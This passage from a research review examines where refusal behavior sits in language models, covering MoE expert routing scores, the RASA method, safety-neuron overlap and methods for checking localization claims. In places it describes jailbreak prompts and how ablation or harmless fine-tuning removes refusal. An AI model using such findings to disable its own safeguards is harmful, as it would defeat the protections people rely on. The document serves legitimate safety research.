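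They conclude that pruning methods succeed because early layers are redundant, so almost any choice of experts looks harmless. This seems right for a single layer, but the redundancy has limits. When Cheng and colleagues disabled half of the experts in every layer of an instruction-tuned OLMoE, its perplexity rose from 11 to at least 233. Ali and colleagues also report that choosing experts by frequency fails in DeepSeek-V2-Lite because of one unusually important expert, so the choice can matter a great deal.

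Averages also hide the positions where experts matter most. In OLMoE's last layer, removing seven experts barely changed the loss at the median position, but at the worst 5% of positions the correct token became at least 14 times less likely. Whether a model refuses can depend on one such position, the first word of the reply, so an expert could be decisive there and still have almost no effect on average.

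The study measured next-token loss on Wikipedia text, not refusal. It also compared only experts that the router had already selected, which leaves out one way that frequency can matter. If we ignore interactions between tokens, the average cost of zeroing expert $i$ throughout a text is

$$\text{cost}_i = f_i \times \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\mathcal{L}_i \mid i \text{ selected}\right]$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which the router selects it. Engmann and colleagues tested whether frequency predicts the second factor, but a frequently used expert can still have a high total cost because $f_i$ is large. An expert that runs on 10% of tokens and costs 0.01 each time has twice the total cost of one that runs on 1% of tokens and costs 0.05. Some pruning methods deliberately focus on the second factor. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026)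 describes one, called REAP, that averages an expert's contribution only over the tokens on which it is active. This helps to keep experts that run rarely but contribute a lot when they do.

### Comparisons that measure refusal

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, found that in 24 of 25 conditions, ranking experts by router gradient identified experts with more influence on refusal than ranking them by routing frequency did. The two signals can also be strongest in different layers. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, reports that Mixtral's routing frequencies are most selective around layers 8–15 of 32, while its router gradients are largest in the final layers.

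The Mixtral analysis used only ten benign and ten harmful prompts, and its gradients measure how sensitive the model's next-token predictions are to the router's weights, rather than how sensitive refusal is. Experts in late layers may also have large gradients partly because their outputs change the residual stream more. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert changed the stream 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first.

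Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. For each expert, they computed how much more often the router ranked it first on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and compared this difference with the refusal margin after an intervention based on the expert's output. Across nine combinations of model and system prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.32, with no consistent sign. Experts with large routing differences had more influence than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS.

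This is fairly strong evidence that a difference in first choices does not reliably predict the effect of this intervention. But the intervention tested only whether an expert's output contains a direction that can influence refusal. It did not remove any expert, so it did not test whether refusal normally depends on that expert. Counting first choices is also a crude measure of routing. GPT-OSS runs four experts per token, and the count ignores three of them, even though the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Marbut and colleagues found that the apparent concentration of routing in a few "safety experts" largely disappeared when they counted all four.

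### A routing score that passed causal tests

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a routing score. Its method, RASA, uses pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbroken one. An expert's score is how much more often the router selects it on the jailbroken version than on the plain one. High-scoring experts are therefore associated with compliance, although the paper calls them "safety-critical".

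RASA trains the high-scoring experts to refuse the jailbroken prompts. It then trains the router to treat both versions of a request similarly, and repeats the two steps. The researchers tested the selection of experts in OLMoE by moving parameters between the original and trained models. The table shows the share of replies to jailbreaks that a judge model rated harmless.

| Model | Harmless replies |
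|---|---|
| Original | 10% |
| Original, with the trained experts inserted | 74% |
| Trained | 100% |
| Trained, with the selected experts restored to their original state | 31% |
| Trained, with an equal number of random experts restored | 92% |

Liang and colleagues interpret the fourth row as evidence that the selected experts are necessary and the second as evidence that they are sufficient. However, RASA froze every expert it had not selected. Restoring the selected experts therefore removes the training, while restoring a random set mostly replaces parameters with identical copies, and would change nothing if none of the experts in that set had been trained. This made the gap between 31% and 92% nearly guaranteed.

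Inserting the trained experts recovered 64 of the 90 percentage points gained, so most of the trained model's improvement is in its experts rather than its router. But the tests do not show that safe behavior in the original model depended on these experts, or that other experts could not have learned the same behavior.

Training an equal number of randomly chosen experts also made the model highly resistant to the jailbreak used in training, so the selected experts were not the only ones that could learn to refuse. But training random experts raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful by 22 to 72 percentage points more than training the selected ones did. The selection therefore helped the model learn to refuse more precisely.

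Liang and colleagues argue that random training works by disturbing the model's routing instead of repairing the experts responsible for unsafe replies. They have better evidence of such a shortcut in models where they trained every parameter. Those models gave harmless replies to 99–100% of jailbreaks, but to only 54–61% when the researchers imposed the original model's routing. With RASA, the rate stayed at 94–96%. This direct intervention on routing shows that routing can contribute substantially to safe behavior after ordinary safety training. However, the intervention changed routing less in RASA's case, because RASA's routing had stayed closer to the original.

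### Agreement with integrated gradients

The researchers ranked OLMoE's experts by integrated gradients and compared the top 128 with RASA's selections. This comparison does not depend on which experts they trained. The Jaccard similarity (the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.58–0.66, so if both lists have 128 experts, they share roughly 94 to 102. Training the experts chosen by integrated gradients gave safety within 2 percentage points of training RASA's selections. The routing score took about 2.4 seconds per sample, compared with 1.5 minutes for integrated gradients.

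The researchers compare this overlap with 0.07, the value expected for two random lists from the whole model. That baseline may be too low, because between 86% and 96% of the experts RASA selected during training were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. If both methods picked 128 experts at random from the 256 in those four layers, the expected overlap would be 0.33. The observed overlap is still well above that, so a shared concentration in early layers probably doesn't fully explain it.

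The selection was also less specific than the paper's description of 10–15% of experts per layer suggests. RASA chose experts separately for each batch of prompts and selected 234–265 different experts in total for each type of jailbreak. Given the layer percentages, it must have trained at least 200 of the 256 experts in the first four layers at some point. When the researchers instead averaged the scores over all batches, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly across the model.

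Liang and colleagues explain this by the high variability of early-layer scores from batch to batch. We would expect that variability if early routing mainly reflects individual words, since each small batch contains a different mix of words. Some of the experts chosen for a given batch may therefore have scored high because of its wording.

### Why the results disagree

The studies by Engmann and Liang's groups conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different scores, interventions and outcomes.

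| | Engmann and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Average use or activity on ordinary text | Difference in use between jailbroken and refused requests |
| Intervention | Zeroing one expert at one token | Training many experts, then restoring or transferring them |
| Outcome | Next-token loss | Harmless replies to jailbreaks |

The studies may disagree partly because they score experts differently. An average over Wikipedia text has little to do with refusal. Liang and colleagues compared two versions of the same request, which removes most of the influence of topic. Differences in wording can still confound this comparison, as in SAFEx, but it is more relevant to refusal than the Wikipedia average.

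Early layers are so redundant that removing one expert will rarely reveal much. Changing more than 200 experts throughout a reply can have a large effect, but that doesn't show that any one of them matters.

The most important difference is probably that zeroing an expert in a finished model shows what the model currently depends on, while training an expert to refuse shows what that expert can learn. Many experts may be able to learn to refuse, especially those that run often on the relevant prompts, since an expert can affect the reply only when it runs. Routing frequency could therefore be a reasonable way to choose experts to train but a poor way to find the ones that already produce refusal.

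## What follows for claims about where safety sits in a model

Suppose a paper reports that refusal sits in 50 neurons. This could mean that an observer can predict refusal from the neurons' activity, that changing them changes refusal, that the model cannot refuse without them, or that no other part of the model matters for refusal. Researchers often have evidence for one of these claims but recommend a use that depends on another.

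| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can predict refusal from the components | A probe or activity score that works on new prompts | Later layers ignore the components |
| Changing the components changes refusal | An intervention that shifts the refusal rate more than the same intervention on random components | The unmodified model refuses by another route |
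| Refusal needs the components | After joint ablation, the model answers requests it used to refuse but still performs ordinary tasks | Refusal needs other components too |
| The components are the only place | A search of the rest of the model finds no other set with a comparable effect | The search missed a set |

A component can be necessary for refusal without being the only one that is. For example, when a trigger component activates an amplifier, refusal can need both. The claim that only one set of components matters is almost always false if taken literally, since changing the token embeddings would also change refusal. A more useful claim is that no other set of similar size has a comparable effect, though one successful ablation isn't enough to show this.

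### What each use requires

A monitor can rely on components that predict safe behavior without causing it, but the prediction has to hold on the prompts the monitor will encounter, including jailbreaks. Otherwise the monitor will miss harmful requests or interrupt harmless ones. The operator should also retest the monitor after every update, because fine-tuning could change the model's replies without changing the monitored components.

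A developer who spares components during pruning needs to know that refusal depends on them and that they still work after everything else on the deletion list is removed. Leaving an important component out of the ranking could stop the model from refusing, while including too many unimportant ones wastes memory. Pruning can also increase refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 55.7% to 93.2%. After such a rise, a developer should check that the model still answers harmless requests.

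Freezing components during fine-tuning requires a further assumption, that changes to the rest of the model won't weaken refusal. If the developer freezes an amplifier but not its trigger, fine-tuning can disable the trigger and leave the amplifier with nothing to amplify. Published results conflict. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing safety regions preserved safe behavior and one that found the opposite. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared many defenses under one protocol, including SPPFT, which freezes middle layers thought to be important for safety (*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, 2026). SPPFT barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, although each result came from a single run.

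The main risk of freezing the wrong components is false confidence. Of the 16 models that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data without a defense, 15 refused less than before. Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate fell from 78.1% to 13.6% after training on code. A developer who trusted a poor choice of frozen components might release such a model without testing it again. Freezing too much also limits what the model can learn from the new data, as *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes.

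Repair needs evidence that changing the chosen components restores refusal without damaging other abilities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one repair method, NLSR, which locates safety-critical neurons and replaces those that differ most from a safer reference model. But the fault may lie in other components. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports restoring safe behavior in the reasoning model R1 by removing neurons related to reasoning, so R1's safety mechanism was evidently still present but inactive. A repair aimed only at safety neurons might have wasted effort or made the model refuse too much.

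Developers should also compare any localized repair with simple retraining. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on one safety example restored alignment after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data included many harmful examples. If that result holds for a given model, the developer may not need to locate the components that cause safe behavior in order to restore it.

### Safety regions from ten datasets

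Li and colleagues argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three requirements. Changing it should change safe behavior, other abilities should stay the same, and different safety datasets should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had mostly tested the first two, so Li and colleagues tested the third.

They examined four methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one. These two score individual parameters by their effect on the loss or on a layer's output. SafeNeuron selects rows and columns of weight matrices that strongly affect the model's internal activations on harmful prompts. NLSR selects parameters in a compact set of weight updates learned during extra safety training. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

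For the first three methods, the researchers found a region $S_i$ from each of ten datasets and computed the overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

The overlap is the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. It was then recomputed after removing the components that the same method selected as important for ordinary, harmless prompts. The ranges in the table cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several region sizes.

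| Method | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap after removing components useful for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The measure is strict because a component must appear in all ten regions to count as shared. Ten random sets, each containing 1% of a model's parameters, would almost certainly have no parameter in common. At that size, SNIP's regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an overlap of 0.29, which is well short of agreement but far above chance, so the method finds some of the same parameters across datasets.

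Many of the neurons that recur across regions seem to be general-purpose. Suppose 100 neurons appear in at least one of ten regions and 60 appear in all ten, for an overlap of 0.6. If 50 of those 60 also matter for ordinary tasks, and none of the other 40 do, removing the 50 leaves 10 shared neurons out of 50, an overlap of 0.2. SafeNeuron's results show a drop of about this size. Li and colleagues describe a related finding from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), in which the parts of weight space that strengthened safe behavior strengthened ordinary usefulness equally.

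High overlap would not prove that a region causes refusal, because components that process common words, or that the model needs for any text, could appear in every region. In an earlier example, rankings by mean activation were almost perfectly stable and still selected the wrong rows.

Low overlap does not prove that the regions lack causal effect, either. If several redundant groups of neurons can each produce refusal, small differences between datasets could determine which group ranks highest. Refusing drug requests may also depend on partly different components from refusing fraud requests. When Li and colleagues used datasets that each covered one kind of harm, the regions identified with SNIP and Wanda were more similar for datasets with more similar content (correlations of 0.51–0.77), but this relationship was weak for SafeNeuron (0.12–0.28).

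Li and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency and do not dispute that the methods have worked in particular settings. The results do count against claims that a method has found the one safety region, because the region it finds changes with the dataset. They also matter for freezing, because a region found from one dataset may leave out components the model needs to refuse other kinds of request.

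SafeLayer has two stages, and the one that intervenes on the model did not replicate. The first stage compares activations on pairs of prompts to find where harmful and harmless prompts start to diverge. Li and colleagues found similar patterns with all ten datasets. The second stage changes the strength of layers and counts refusals of alarming but harmless prompts to determine exactly where the safety layers end. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so the researchers tried phrase matching and GPT-4 as a judge, but neither reproduced the published results. In Llama 3, the estimated endpoint was layer 13, 16 or 28 depending on the dataset. The difference in judges may explain some of this.

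### Whether locating a behavior helps to edit it

The debate about whether knowing where a model stores information helps in editing it began with research on facts rather than safety. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. They located each fact with causal tracing, which disrupts the subject of a sentence, restores the activations at certain layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then applied an editing method called ROME at various layers to replace each fact with a false one.

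Edits generally worked no better where tracing effects were larger. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods and measures of success.

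Causal tracing measures which layers carry a fact in the current model, while editing tests which layers can override it. The two methods can give different results because a later layer can override information stored in an earlier one.

Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a behavior can appear localized because of the edit chosen. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B for their association with truthful answers. A simple edit based on average activations worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well, and both sets were about as effective as training all the heads. Of 24 heads they tested individually, five worked equally well alone, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

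This is strong evidence that a successful edit does not identify a unique location. It is weaker evidence about interventional localization, because Wang and Veitch chose the heads with probes. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers, but not on the answers the model wrote.

Others have argued that better localization does help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers that look up a fact instead of those that later extract it, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that remains in the residual stream. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), edits to random neurons were less successful and less likely to carry over to related questions than edits to carefully selected ones.

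The best evidence for localization comes from models in which researchers know where the information is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, allowing each group of details to update only a chosen 5% of the eligible parameters. They then applied three methods for removing information and checked whether each method had mainly changed the parameters assigned to that information. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model.

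A simple method that knew the true locations scored 0.915. In both models, further training brought back fewer deleted email addresses after this method than after the others. For phone and license numbers, however, the best ordinary method was equally resistant. The researchers deliberately confined the information to certain parameters, and they acknowledge that memories in an ordinary model may be more spread out. Their results show that knowing the right location can help when one exists, but they don't show that refusal has a particular location.

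Fine-tuning adds another difficulty because components can change roles during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B while updating only 800 weight matrices. Updating matrices selected by circuit discovery worked no better than updating random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, although both worked better than updating everything. Circuits found after ordinary fine-tuning were a better guide to which matrices to update, which supports the researchers' explanation that the original circuits were outdated. Attention circuits changed more than MLP circuits. For removing hazardous biological knowledge, which relies heavily on MLPs, the selected matrices had a small advantage, with a forgetting score of 0.736 versus 0.716 for random ones.

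Recent safety tests have shown large improvements but provide weaker evidence about where safety sits in a model. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to select neurons that respond to harmful prompts and trained only those neurons. Across ten text models, the share of jailbreaks that produced unsafe replies fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, about the same as with full fine-tuning (1.0%). When the neurons were instead selected by another method, SN-Tune, the rate after training was 50.4%. How the neurons are selected or trained clearly matters, but the comparison did not include random neurons trained in the same way. In the earlier study of RASA, training random experts also made a model resist jailbreaks, so good results after training do not show that the selection was responsible.

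Seth and colleagues describe a case in which the layers identified by localization scores were not the best place to intervene. A model fine-tuned on loan decisions had stopped refusing requests that violated fair-lending rules, and the scores pointed to late layers. Strong steering there severely damaged the model's usefulness, while gentler steering in early layers raised fair-lending refusals from 4.2% to 8.3%. These percentages match 1/24 and 2/24, so if there were 24 prompts, the improvement was a single refusal. The two interventions also differed in strength, so the case is weak evidence about location.

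*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localized edits with ordinary fine-tuning as ways to correct AI agents in five model families, and concluded that localized editing has real but limited value. Ordinary fine-tuning passed every check in nine of ten runs outside the Qwen family but failed in all three Qwen runs. Localized editing therefore seems worth testing, with ordinary fine-tuning as the default it must outperform.

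### How to check a localization claim

The following procedure would test whether refusal depends on a proposed set of components. A monitor needs only the steps on matched prompts, candidate scores and new kinds of harm.

1. **Match the prompts.** Pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, so that topic does not confound the ranking.

2. **Use cheap scores only to propose candidates.** Activity, routing and gradient scores can reduce thousands of components to a manageable list. *Tripwire* (2026) warns that neurons selected by a probe may merely correlate with the safety judgment, and that the usual selection rules do not control the share of false selections. Including some low-scoring components in the later tests gives a rough idea of how many important ones the score misses.

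3. **Test necessity and sufficiency.** Patch activations in both directions between the matched prompts. Redundant components can fail the necessity test, and components that work only in combination can fail the sufficiency test.

4. **Compare with random sets from the same layers.** Damage to any part of an early layer may change the reply. If the proposed set has a larger effect than each of 20 random sets with the same number and type of components per layer, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 21. The researcher should also check performance on ordinary tasks.

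5. **Ablate the candidates together and search again.** Backup components may become visible only after the main ones are gone. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found 76 safety neurons in Qwen2.5-VL in its first search, then 22 more, then another 7. A single search would have missed more than a quarter of them.

6. **Judge complete replies.** A change in the first word's probability may not change what the model does, as with the leading head in Phi-4-mini. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating 50 neurons disrupted a model's stock refusal phrases, but the model still had other safe responses, such as warning about harm. A phrase-matching test would have counted this as a loss of safety.

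7. **Test kinds of harm that played no part in the selection.** The same study found that only 66% of the top 50 neurons for suicide-related prompts were also in the general safety set, and that the most important general neuron did not rank among the top 500 for those prompts. On 7 of 17 suicide prompts, ablating the general set even turned an unclear reply into a refusal. A set selected on one mixture of harms may therefore have no effect, or the opposite effect, on another.

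Passing all seven steps would support the claim that refusal needs these components on the tested kinds of prompt. It would not show that they are the only components refusal depends on. To investigate that, the researcher would have to search the rest of the model for other sets with similar effects, and could report only how thorough the search was. A developer who plans to freeze the components should also fine-tune the model with them frozen and measure refusal afterward, because tests on a fixed model can't show how the other components will change.

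### Stating the assumptions

Even a careful experiment depends on assumptions that readers may not notice. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a norm borrowed from economics, where researchers usually state the conditions under which their data support a causal conclusion. A paper should:

- state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only an association;
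- name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, or explain what result would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Claims based on activation patching can depend on assumptions such as that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the outcome measure captures the behavior of interest. A study of refusal could test the last assumption by generating full replies. If the refusal margin fell but the model still refused, the result would support a claim only about the margin.

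Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions, and three more did so in part. None fully tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is.

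In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no dedicated sections on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure for a statement of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether papers partly disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller audit is more informative on this point because it included the main text.

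Readers can't evaluate a causal claim without knowing what it assumes, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate. The requirement to say which result would count against an assumption is probably the best protection, because a generic paragraph can't satisfy it. For example, researchers who claim that refusal depends on certain heads could specify in advance how many refusals must disappear when they ablate those heads, and how much larger that drop must be than when they ablate random heads from the same layers.
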